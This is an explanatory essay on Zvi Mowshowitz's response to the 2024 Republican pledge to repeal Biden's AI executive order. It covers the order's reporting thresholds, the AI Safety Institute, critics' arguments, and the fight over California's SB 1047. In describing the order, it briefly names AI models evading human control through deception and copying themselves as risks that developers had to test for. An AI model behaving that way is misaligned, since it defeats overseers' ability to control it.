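# Zvi Mowshowitz on the 2024 Republican pledge to repeal Biden's AI executive order

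## What Biden's order required and what the Republicans promised

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was his main policy on artificial intelligence. In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its election platform to repeal the order, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Zvi Mowshowitz followed the dispute from the start in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. Each week he publishes a long post that gathers the AI news, quotes researchers, executives and politicians on it, and argues with them. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone, but he also distrusts most regulation in most other areas, so he began with some sympathy for both sides.

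### What companies had to report

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to the president's own officials. Biden's order was almost 20,000 words long, and nearly all of it was about what federal agencies should do. Only a short part applied to private companies. In section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model".

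The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and worked across many kinds of task. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. Examples included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. Models that met these criteria were covered even if they had safeguards.

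A developer can't be sure before training whether a model will be good at such things, but does know roughly how much computation the training will use, and the order used that as its test. Until the Commerce Department settled on other technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason for the lower threshold, but presumably it was set because biological models tend to be much smaller and bear more directly on weapons.

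Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. The rule covered machines in a single data centre, joined by fast connections, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The threshold for models was based on the total number of operations over the whole training run, although Fortune, in a July 2024 comparison of the presidential candidates, described it as a number of calculations per second. At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster exactly at the reporting threshold for clusters would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below that speed, so a real run would take longer.

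Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, cite researchers' estimates that no one had used as many as 10^26 operations to train a model by 2023, though OpenAI's GPT-4 was just under that number. If they are right, the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations covered no finished model when Biden signed the order and was aimed at the next generation.

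Under Biden's order, a company that set out in 2024 to train a language model with 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, had to tell the Commerce Department about the planned training run and its physical and digital security. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters) and how it protected them. The company had to share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and describe what it had done to meet safety objectives. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, the results had to cover any the company had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. If the company owned a computing cluster above the threshold, it had to report that too. These reports were required on an ongoing basis.

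After reporting, the company could carry on without waiting for an answer. Section 4.2 did not require a licence to train the model or approval to release it, even if the company published the weights for anyone to download. If the company's tests showed that the model gave real help to someone building a biological weapon, it had to report the result and any measures it had taken, but the section did not require it to take any. A second company, training an ordinary language model with 5 × 10^25 operations on a cluster below the threshold, met neither numerical test.

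An executive order has legal effect only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*. Biden based these demands on an unusual source of authority, the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence. The stated purpose was to ensure and verify the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for defence and critical infrastructure. Some Republicans in Congress called this a flawed use of the law, according to David Robusto of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*. Robusto adds that the Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to establish the reporting requirements, but did not finalise it before Biden left office.

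### What agencies had to do

The rest of the order is a long list of tasks for the government itself. Harris and Jaikaran, of the Congressional Research Service, count more than 100 actions by over 50 federal bodies. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists 150 requirements. Part of the gap may be because 42 of Stanford's requirements had no deadline, and leaving those out gives 108.

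The order required the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Science officials had to write a screening framework for firms that sell synthetic DNA. Another office had to report on the risks and benefits of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The order also called for easier visas for AI specialists, a pilot scheme to give researchers computing power, principles for employers, and guidance on discrimination in hiring, housing and public benefits. The largest group in Stanford's count, with 21 requirements, was about getting people who understand AI to work for the government.

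Most of Biden's order put no direct burden on AI developers, though some of it could lead to rules that would. By July 2024 the order had produced guidance on how agencies may use AI in high-risk settings such as benefits, and a final rule applying non-discrimination requirements to AI in health programmes, according to Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI-safety order* (2024).

### Where the AI Safety Institute came from

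Section 4.1 of Biden's order, which covers testing, assigns that work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency inside the Commerce Department, and names no new institute. Press accounts, however, often describe the order itself as creating the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. For example, a press summary in the Benton Institute's *Trump plans to dismantle Biden AI safeguards after victory* (2024) lists AISI's creation among the order's core provisions.

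The Commerce Department announced AISI on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, according to *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a client note from the law firm Akin Gump. The institute was still closely connected to the order. The department's press release, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), credits the president in its title and says the institute will support the duties the order had just assigned to the department.

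AISI depended on the order for its purpose but not for its legal existence. Robusto writes that the department set up AISI under powers it had long held, so cancelling the order left AISI in place, with its staff working until told otherwise. Its position was still weak because a new administration could redirect it without changing any statute. Members of both parties had sponsored bills to write it into law, but Congress had not enacted one.

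The U.S. AI Safety Institute's access to models didn't come from the Defense Production Act either. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving the institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. These agreements were voluntary, so ending compulsory reporting would not by itself end them.

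### What Mowshowitz made of the order in 2023

Mowshowitz spent Halloween 2023 reading the whole order and came out mildly in favour. He summarised it as a document that "mostly demands a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government". He thought the reporting requirement was the most important part and stressed that it barred no activity. He also thought its thresholds were well chosen, since lower ones would have met more resistance and higher ones would have had too little effect. He disliked the use of the Defense Production Act ("seriously can we please stop doing that") and thought the order's definition of AI was terrible, so loose that it might cover an automated toilet flusher. He was more concerned with what would come next, because he read the order mainly as a prelude to possible government action. People who wanted AI regulated might mistake it for real progress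 and stop pushing, while people who didn't could reasonably fear that a duty to report would slowly grow into heavier duties covering more and more systems. Mowshowitz took that fear seriously because he thinks this has happened in many other industries. He did not expect it here, but thought it worth watching for.

### Why one signature could end it

An executive order is useful as a foundation for later action only if it lasts, and it may not outlast the president who signs it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) explains that each president is generally free to amend, repeal or replace any earlier order. Its example is a rule George H. W. Bush issued in April 1992, which made federal contractors tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the rule in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in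 February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009.

A president can revoke an executive order quickly by issuing a new one, without a vote in Congress or a period of public comment. Staff can draft the new order before the inauguration, and it can take effect before the Federal Register prints it. The Republicans used the word "repeal", which normally refers to Congress undoing a law, while the legal term for undoing an executive order is "revocation".

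Revoking the order does not undo everything done under it. Divyansh Kaushik, a senior fellow at American Policy Ventures, told Defense One that agencies would have to go through rulemaking again to withdraw any final rules. An unnamed source at a technology trade association said that, because many of the deadlines had already passed, cancelling the order would "likely be inconsequential" apart from the reporting requirement. That seems too strong. Finished documents can survive its revocation, but Robusto judged continuing programmes, guidance and unfinished regulations to be much more vulnerable.

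### The pledge

On 2 December 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order, Trump held a campaign rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which Barton (2023) covered in *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*. Trump told the crowd that on his first day back in office he would cancel the order and outlaw using AI "to censor the speech of American citizens". According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he also claimed that Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, had used AI to censor political speech.

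The complaint about censorship poorly matches the order's contents. As Defense One pointed out, the order did not address social media moderation or officials' contacts with social media companies about disinformation. Its closest provision was a push for watermarks and other standards for identifying AI-generated content.

Seven months later the promise went into the platform of the Republican Party (2024). The document is dated 8 July 2024, the day a party committee approved it, and convention delegates formally adopted it on 15 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. (TIME's report on the pledge misdates the adoption to 8 June.) AI comes up in the chapter on the economy, under the heading "Champion Innovation", between cryptocurrency and space travel. It is not among the twenty numbered promises at the front of the document.

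The whole AI policy is two sentences long. The first begins "We will repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and accuses the order of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, without naming them. The most likely candidates are the order's passages on equity and civil rights, since its threshold of 10^26 operations is not clearly left-wing or right-wing. The second sentence proposes replacing the order with "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

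The platform does not specify what such a policy would contain or whether any company would still have to report anything to the government. Defense One asked the Republican National Committee why the party wanted to repeal the order and what AI policies it supported, but the committee provided no further information. The Trump campaign did not reply.

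## The Republican case for repeal, and how Vance and Young differed

The platform gave almost no reasons for repeal, but critics of the order had been publishing theirs since the week Biden signed it. They argued that Biden had used a defence law too broadly, bypassed Congress and favoured the largest companies, and that companies required to report their work would eventually need permission to do it. Republicans who shared these complaints wanted quite different policies after repeal.

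### The president's power

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the legal argument to a House subcommittee in 2024. The Defense Production Act exists to increase production. Thierer said the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head" by using it to curtail some kinds of innovation. He cited a letter from twenty state attorneys general, who complained that the order was about "regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything". According to a brief from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, earlier presidents used the act for tangible supply and production crises.

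This argument applies to only a small part of the order. Chilson (2024), another critic who testified to the House, conceded that many of the actions Biden directed were lawful, because they gathered information or told agencies to use their existing powers, and he called some of them advisable. His legal objection was to section 4.2, which put new duties on private companies. Someone who accepted that objection could have removed the reporting requirement and kept nearly everything else, but the platform promised to repeal the whole order.

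The complaint about Congress applies more widely. Thierer said in the Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree". Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had made the same case in November 2023, in Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. He argued that passing a law, unlike issuing an executive order, leaves a record of who argued for what and gives opponents a chance to object beforehand. He also complained that new presidents scrap their predecessors' orders on day one, and compared this to building something ambitious under the constant threat of a reorganisation.

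That's a good argument against governing AI by executive order, but it's awkward for the pledge, which promised another day-one reversal. To meet Sinofsky's objection, the party would have had to promise a law. Thierer did want a law, and asked Congress for a national framework that relied on existing agencies and overrode state and local AI rules.

He also blamed Biden for the lack of one. In July 2024 he said in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that the order had "derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". But on the day Biden signed it, he wrote in the R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage* that Congress was struggling with the subject and that comprehensive legislation was "unlikely in the near term", which suggests there was little momentum to derail.

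These critics offer less support for the platform's charge of "Radical Leftwing ideas". Thierer did object to the order's open-ended language on "algorithmic discrimination", which he thought could start a new regulatory regime that Congress had never authorised. But the newsletter Transformer reported that Ami Fields-Meyer, who worked on the order, pointed out that it also contained rigorous national security safeguards, and said Americans should worry if the Trump campaign considered those radical.

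### Large companies and small ones

Sinofsky called the order a clear case of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape their industry's rules in ways that keep out rivals. He imagined a 1970s government that feared databases and let IBM build them and help write the rules. Everyone else had to keep their databases small or follow rules that no start-up could afford. Sinofsky thought Biden's order would work in much the same way, because it gave 29 officials of roughly cabinet rank a part in overseeing AI, and only a very large company could deal with that many departments.

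He was especially scornful of the threshold of 10^26 operations. He compared setting it to a regulator noticing that the biggest early spreadsheets have 255 rows and making that the legal maximum, unaware that the number reflects the chips of the time. He guessed that the big companies had proposed the AI thresholds because these limits would not interfere with their plans, though he admitted he had "no idea" where the numbers came from.

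But a high threshold exempts small companies. According to Transformer, Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, said in July 2024 that as far as she knew, nobody had reached it yet. Companies were also allowed to exceed 10^26, so the spreadsheet comparison works better as a warning that, as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would apply to smaller and smaller companies unless officials kept raising it.

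Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, so they had a financial stake in the question. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) wrote that successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by winning rules that newcomers can't meet. Eleven days later, in the podcast episode *Trump Vs. Biden*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) explained why they were backing Trump. Andreessen said that Biden's officials were going to "enshrine basically an OPEC of AI", referring to the oil exporters' cartel (Fortune, 2024). Their other two main complaints were Biden's treatment of cryptocurrency and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which Andreessen called the final straw.

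In 2024 many of the biggest companies were opposing AI regulation, which one wouldn't expect if it served them. The American Edge Project, a group that had received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, spent at least $150,000 between February and June on Facebook advertisements against AI regulation. Transformer found two arguments in more than 150 of them, that regulation would hurt small businesses and that China would overtake the United States. In California, no big technology company publicly supported SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Transformer found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against it or members of organisations that were. This counts against the idea that a cartel was forming, though it doesn't prove that Biden's order was bad for the companies.

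### Whether the order limited anything

In the podcast's most alarming story, Andreessen described a private meeting that he and Horowitz had with Biden's officials. He said the officials told them that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to any mathematics that led AI in a bad direction. He said he was quoting verbatim, and that he couldn't tolerate the thought of linear algebra becoming a state secret. An official may have said this, but the order itself gave nobody such a power.

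Mowshowitz replied in his newsletter of 18 July 2024, two days after the podcast. He was most annoyed by the title of one chapter, which FinTech Weekly lists as "Discussion on Executive Order limiting math operations in AI", and took it as a sign of deep bad faith. "There are no limits in the executive order on anything whatsoever," he wrote, apart from a duty to announce what you are doing. He also thought it meaningless to call a training run of 10^26 operations "math", since every computer is math in the same sense, and so is the universe.

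He was right about training and releasing models, though "announce" is too mild a word for handing over red-team results and security details. "Anything whatsoever" also goes too far for the order as a whole, because it had already led to a binding rule against discrimination by AI in health programmes.

The bigger problem with Mowshowitz's reply to the podcast is that it doesn't answer Thierer's fear about what would come later. On the day Biden signed the order, Thierer predicted that agencies could slowly turn NIST's voluntary guidance into a "back-door regulatory regime". He expected the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, to treat the order as an invitation, and he thought the government might use its purchasing power to dictate how companies build AI. He warned that developers could end up needing layers of "bureaucratic permission slips"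 before launching anything. None of these predictions depends on the order's text containing a limit. Mowshowitz himself had called the fear reasonable in 2023.

It is hard to say how likely that future was. The Commerce Department could have lowered the threshold without a vote in Congress, and a report of a dangerous result would have created pressure to act. But the department moved slowly even on its reporting rule.

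A president can rule out licensing in writing, as Trump did in an order of 2 June 2026, which the think tank CSIS describes in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* quotes the order's statement that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Biden's order had no such clause, and one would have been a better reply to Thierer than Mowshowitz's. But a RealClearMarkets opinion piece, *A Safety Obsessed White House Threatens AI's American Future* (2026), praised Trump for prohibiting licences and still warned that his voluntary programme for vetting models could turn into a "regulatory barrage against innovation". Some critics apparently see any federal programme that examines models as a first step towards licensing them, even if its text rules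 that out.

### Vance and the large companies

The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans’ Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2024) lists JD Vance, then a senator from Ohio, as present at a hearing on 11 July 2024, three days after the platform came out. Axios' *Senate Commerce tries to boost AI and privacy before August recess* (2024) called him a leading contender to be Trump's running mate, and Trump chose him within days.

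Vance began by admitting that some things about AI worried him, such as more believable chatbots making it easier for predators to reach children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. But he feared that people were using this "legitimate concern" to justify rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have". He said that chief executives of companies already ahead in AI very often came to Congress to describe terrible dangers and ask for regulation as quickly as possible. He suspected that rules made under such pressure would help those companies more than consumers. At the same hearing, Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri more bluntly accused the Biden administration and big tech of an "unholy alliance" to crowd out future competitors.

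So far Vance sounds like Andreessen, but they disagreed about antitrust. Vance had praised Lina Khan, the chair of the FTC, for acting against the large AI companies, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #39*. Thierer thought Khan had "radicalized the agency" and listed the order's encouragement of the FTC among his greater concerns. Andreessen and Horowitz complained that regulators were stopping big companies from buying start-ups, and such sales are one of the main ways investors like them get paid. Everyone in this argument claimed to be defending small companies, but Vance was willing to use the government against the large ones to do it.

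He also differed from Thierer about state regulation. At the hearing he said that states sometimes do something smart and sometimes something "very stupid", and that Congress could learn from both before it imposed a national system. He was asking about data privacy, but his reasoning is hard to reconcile with Thierer's wish to pre-empt state AI laws early.

The Center for AI Safety reported that Vance also defended open-weight models as the best way to prevent left-wing bias in AI, and dismissed their risks. Presumably his reasoning is that if anyone can download and change a model, no single company's politics will determine what everyone gets. This is a weak argument for repeal, since the order let companies publish their weights.

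Mowshowitz wrote that Vance was "clearly smart" but that there were "no signs he understands AI or has given it any real thought". He guessed that Vance favoured open models mostly because he disliked the big technology companies. Mowshowitz's assessment was a little harsh, because a week earlier Vance had set out a definite theory of who gains from regulation. But the theory was about companies and would apply about as well to banks. The one danger Vance described came from a slightly better version of the chatbots people already had. He did not discuss what far more capable systems might do, the question Mowshowitz cares about most.

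In February 2025 Vance, by then vice president, spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He opened by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. From the New World, a newsletter that cheered the speech, quotes him as saying that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, leaders should ask whom those regulations would benefit. He evidently still held the suspicion of incumbents he had voiced at the Senate hearing.

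But Vance's attitude to the companies had softened. He promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech and all other developers", and he objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, including some of the kind he had praised Khan for pursuing. About half of Mowshowitz's verdict still holds after the speech. Vance had by then thought about AI as an industry and a national interest, but he told the summit that the usual response to new technology was "too risk averse", and he treated calls for safety rules largely as a tactic of large companies.

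### Young's forecast

Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana who had said he would not endorse Trump, expected the pledge to matter very little. In ChinaTalk's *Sen. Young on Tech Legislation (AI, Chips, Chevron, Civil Service)*, an interview from 10 July 2024, the host, Jordan Schneider, read him the pledge and said it sounded like the end of AISI. Young replied that such things are sometimes written by "22-year-old interns" who get the AI portfolio because they know how to use ChatGPT. He found the passage vague and was not greatly concerned.

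He put more trust in his own conversations. He said that certain former Trump officials, who would probably serve again, were excited about AI but saw a need for some "responsible regulatory structure". He said they acknowledged that some parts of Biden's order "were quite wise and need to be put into law" and that others would have to be revisited. He forecast "mostly continuity and evolution" from one administration to the next.

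If Young was right, the people who expected to run AI policy disagreed with the people who wrote the platform. But he named no officials and no provisions, so nobody could check his claim. Officials who hope to return to government have good reason to be agreeable to a senator, and Young, who had refused to endorse Trump, may not have been among the first to hear Trump's plans. Young also had a stake in the answer, because he and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, had proposed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would establish AISI in law. He mentioned the bill to students while discussing the risk that AI could help someone develop "superbugs", according to The Observer's *Sen. Todd Young discusses AI* (2024). In May 2026, Sen. Todd Young's office (2026) still cited it among the bills he had introduced.

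A senator worried about superbugs could easily find parts of Biden's order worth keeping, such as the requirement for test results on biological weapons. Like Young, Republican John Thune of South Dakota expected legislation. Transformer reported him saying that if the party won a majority, "for sure we'll be doing something in that space". Thierer also wanted a law, but mainly one that would protect developers from regulation.

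### The draft order

A week after Young's interview, the Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) described a different plan. Trump's allies were drafting an executive order with a section called "Make America First in AI". The order would start a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology, require an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations", and create "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect AI systems from foreign adversaries.

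An anonymous source told the Post that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit run by former Trump officials, had worked on the draft. The institute's spokeswoman, Hilton Beckham, said that the document was not its "official position", that it did not coordinate with any campaign, and that it received thousands of policy ideas every month. That does not rule out its employees' involvement. The Trump campaign answered with a link to a 2023 statement that no policy was official unless it came from Trump or an authorised member of the campaign. The draft is good evidence of what some people around Trump wanted, but not of what he had decided.

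The plan also fits badly with the rest of the case for repeal. Andreessen had just told listeners how much it disturbed him when officials compared AI to nuclear physics, yet Trump's allies named their programme after the atomic bomb project. The Post noted that more military spending on AI would probably benefit existing Pentagon contractors such as Palantir, Anduril and Scale, so the government would hardly be withdrawing from the industry. Trump's allies accepted that somebody should evaluate AI models, but wanted industry to lead the work. The large developers had the most experience of testing frontier models, and Vance had warned the Senate about their influence over AI rules.

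## Why Mowshowitz thought the pledge was made, and why he turned to the states

Three days after the Republicans released their platform, Mowshowitz gave his explanation of the pledge in *AI #72*, his newsletter of 11 July 2024. He thought Trump wanted the order gone because Biden had issued it. He added that Trump thinks regulations are bad, and joked that Trump makes an exception for the ones that get him paid. He also listed lobbying, or even bribery, by Andreessen and Horowitz's firm and others who value their profits above all, but marked this cause as optional. He conceded that nobody could ever know for sure.

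He then argued that the pledge greatly strengthened the case for state laws, above all for SB 1047, the California bill on the largest models.

### Trump's motives

Mowshowitz gave little evidence for his explanation. His main evidence was that Trump had promised to cancel the order "the first time he was asked". Trump made the promise in a rally speech in December 2023, apparently without being asked, but that fits the explanation at least as well.

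Trump's rally speech is better evidence. He complained about censorship, which the order barely touched, and reports of the speech mention no complaint about the Defense Production Act or the reporting requirement. If Thierer's arguments had persuaded him, he would probably have raised one. He also promised to cancel the whole order, not just the reporting requirement. This looks more like opposition to Biden than a considered objection to section 4.2. It is also consistent with a sincere worry about censorship, which isn't on Mowshowitz's list.

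The lobbying theory is the weakest part of Mowshowitz's explanation. He offered no evidence for it, and Andreessen and Horowitz did not publicly back Trump until July 2024, seven months after the rally. They may have lobbied him privately before then, but the rest of the explanation doesn't depend on it.

Even if Mowshowitz was right about Trump's motives, they explained only why Trump wanted repeal. Thierer could still have had good reasons to support it. In discussing the pledge, Mowshowitz doesn't address the critics' objections about the Defense Production Act and Congress, although he had agreed with the one about the Act in 2023.

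Trump's motives matter more for predicting what he would do next. If he objected to particular provisions, Biden's officials could have tried to save the order by rewriting them. If he objected to Biden, rewriting it would not help, but Trump might later accept a similar policy under his own name. Mowshowitz told readers to expect repeal "with no expectation of similar principles being enshrined in federal law". That advice depends mostly on Trump disliking regulation, because if he disliked only Biden, he might still accept a Republican version.

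### Whether SB 1047 made AI partisan

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded Answer.AI, had a different explanation. According to Mowshowitz, Howard gloated that SB 1047 had made AI a partisan issue, just as he had warned. Howard was not neutral, since the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists his company as opposing the bill unless amended. Mowshowitz called his claim "Obvious Nonsense" and gave three replies.

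Mowshowitz's first argument was about dates. According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, about two months after Trump's promise. Mowshowitz exaggerated slightly when he said that Trump had spoken long before the bill was on anyone's mind, because Wiener had published an outline of such a law in September 2023. But nothing suggests that Trump had heard of the outline. Mowshowitz also asked whether anyone really believed that Trump would have kept the order if California had chosen a different policy, and it's hard to see why Trump would have.

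His second reply was that SB 1047 was passing with "robust bipartisan" support, usually or always with at least 90% in favour. The table lists the main votes, taken from LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) and BillSponsor.

| Date (2024) | Body | Yes | No | Share of votes cast in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 | 100% |
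| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 | 97% |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy Committee | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 | 79% |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 | 75% |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the amended bill | 30 | 9 | 77% |

Mowshowitz's figure was correct for every vote before his newsletter came out, but "bipartisan" is more doubtful. All four of the bill's sponsors were Democrats. The bill had some Republican support on 23 April, when two Republicans and nine Democrats voted yes and three Republicans were absent, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024). But LegiScan's roll call for the Assembly Privacy Committee on 18 June shows eight Democrats voting yes and all three Republicans absent.

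The lopsided Senate vote of 21 May doesn't settle it either. Plural Policy's record of a vote on another bill lists 31 Democrats and nine Republicans in the chamber, but one of those Republicans, Marie Alvarado-Gil, was a Democrat until August 2024. So there were 32 Democrats in May, and the bill got 32 votes, which means the total alone doesn't show that any Republican supported it. Few Republicans were fighting the bill in the spring, but many weren't voting for it.

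Opposition grew in August, after Mowshowitz wrote, though Senator Scott Wiener's office still called the final Senate vote bipartisan.

Howard may have meant something broader than Trump's motives. A fight over a Democrat's bill in California could have pushed technology investors towards the Republicans and made AI safety look like a Democratic cause. The dates don't rule that out. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm was among the bill's registered opponents, but the two men's main complaints in explaining their support for Trump were about Biden's policies, so that support is poor evidence for Howard's theory.

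### What voters wanted

Mowshowitz's third reply was that voters of both parties agreed about AI. The newest evidence was a late June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that favours "a more cautious path" in AI development. AIPI, which shared the results with TIME, found that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

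The margin of error was 3.4 percentage points for the whole sample. It would be larger for either party alone, perhaps around five points, so the exact match between the parties is partly luck. But even a ten-point gap would have left large majorities in both parties.

The wording is a bigger problem. AIPI described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Few people would oppose that goal, and AIPI mentioned no downside of being careful except losing the race. Answers to a second question, about how America should use its lead in AI, were less lopsided. Half of voters wanted to use the lead to stop any country from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to beat China.

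Mowshowitz judged from earlier surveys that AIPI slanted its questions "not egregiously, but not zero either", and he noted that it hadn't yet posted the details of this poll. He also said nobody knew whether people cared enough about AI to change their votes. He still thought such polls showed "definitively" that the public was suspicious and fearful of AI, and that politicians would come under pressure once voters paid more attention to it.

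Other polls mostly support his claim that the parties agree. America's New Majority Project found that 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, although the threat of Chinese leadership could soften their support. Americans seem to favor caution less when a pollster tells them it means losing to China. When Public First asked them to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if a country like China took the lead, 43% chose the frontier and 35% chose responsible development.

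A December 2025 Fox News poll found that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to AI development, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Respondents didn't agree on who should regulate AI, however, which was the question Mowshowitz needed them to answer. Someone can want careful development and still prefer to leave it to Congress or the companies.

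The polls also provide little evidence about Howard's claim if he was talking about politicians. Parties often fight over subjects their voters roughly agree on, especially when those voters have other priorities.

### The case for state law

Mowshowitz thought the best argument against a California law was that the federal government could do the job better, either through Congress or through existing agencies acting under Biden's order, and that a state law might make a federal one harder to pass. He considered this argument strong if Congress and the White House were capable of acting. But Trump was the favourite to win the election and had promised to cancel the order, and Mowshowitz suspected that the Supreme Court would prevent agencies from filling the gap. He therefore turned to the states, asking, "What other option do we have?"

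The bill's opponents really were relying on the federal government. In April 2024 CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety appropriately. According to the California Senate judiciary committee's analysis on CalMatters, a coalition of industry associations told the committee the same month that Biden's order already required companies to report to the government, that NIST was working on testing guidelines, and that a separate state law would cause confusion. The Republican pledge badly weakened this argument, since a company can't sensibly oppose a state law by citing a federal duty that may be gone in six months.

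In August the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) still called for a national approach and pointed to the voluntary commitments that many of its members had made to the White House. Those commitments could survive repeal, but a company could also abandon them.

Mowshowitz's doubts about Congress and the agencies were reasonable too. TIME described federal AI legislation as unlikely soon, and reported that a recent Supreme Court ruling had limited agencies' power to apply broad laws to new circumstances. Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, said the ruling made it harder to rely on agencies when Congress was slow. Young and Thune were more hopeful about a federal law, but neither could name a bill that was close to passing.

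The weaker premise is that the best objection to SB 1047 was that Washington should regulate AI instead. Many of the opponents' other complaints had nothing to do with federal action. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, argued that responsibility for misuse should fall on the people who misuse a model, that the threshold of 10^26 operations was arbitrary, and that the bill's shutdown requirement might amount to a ban on open-weight models. The industry coalition called the bill's standards vague and perhaps impossible to meet. Any of these complaints that were valid in June remained valid after the platform came out.

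They mattered because SB 1047 went much further than Biden's order. In the version before the Assembly in July, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down, and outside audits. The final bill would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The order's section on reporting had no such prohibition. Someone who only wanted to replace what repeal would remove could have asked California for a reporting law instead.

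States also couldn't take over some of the order's work. California can demand a company's test results, but it doesn't have the Department of Energy's classified knowledge of nuclear weapons, which officials need to judge some of the most serious risks.

Mowshowitz's argument also supports state bills that he wouldn't want. In *AI #88* (October 2024), he attacked a draft Texas bill that placed EU-style requirements on particular uses of AI. He didn't object in principle to state regulation, but he wanted it aimed at the most capable models. States may not choose that kind once the federal government steps back.

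The other danger is pre-emption, in which the federal government overrides or blocks state laws. Mowshowitz considered whether a California law would make a federal law harder to pass, but not whether it would make a worse federal law easier to pass. Companies facing different rules in several states might lobby Congress to cancel them all and put little in their place. Thierer was already asking Congress to override state rules.

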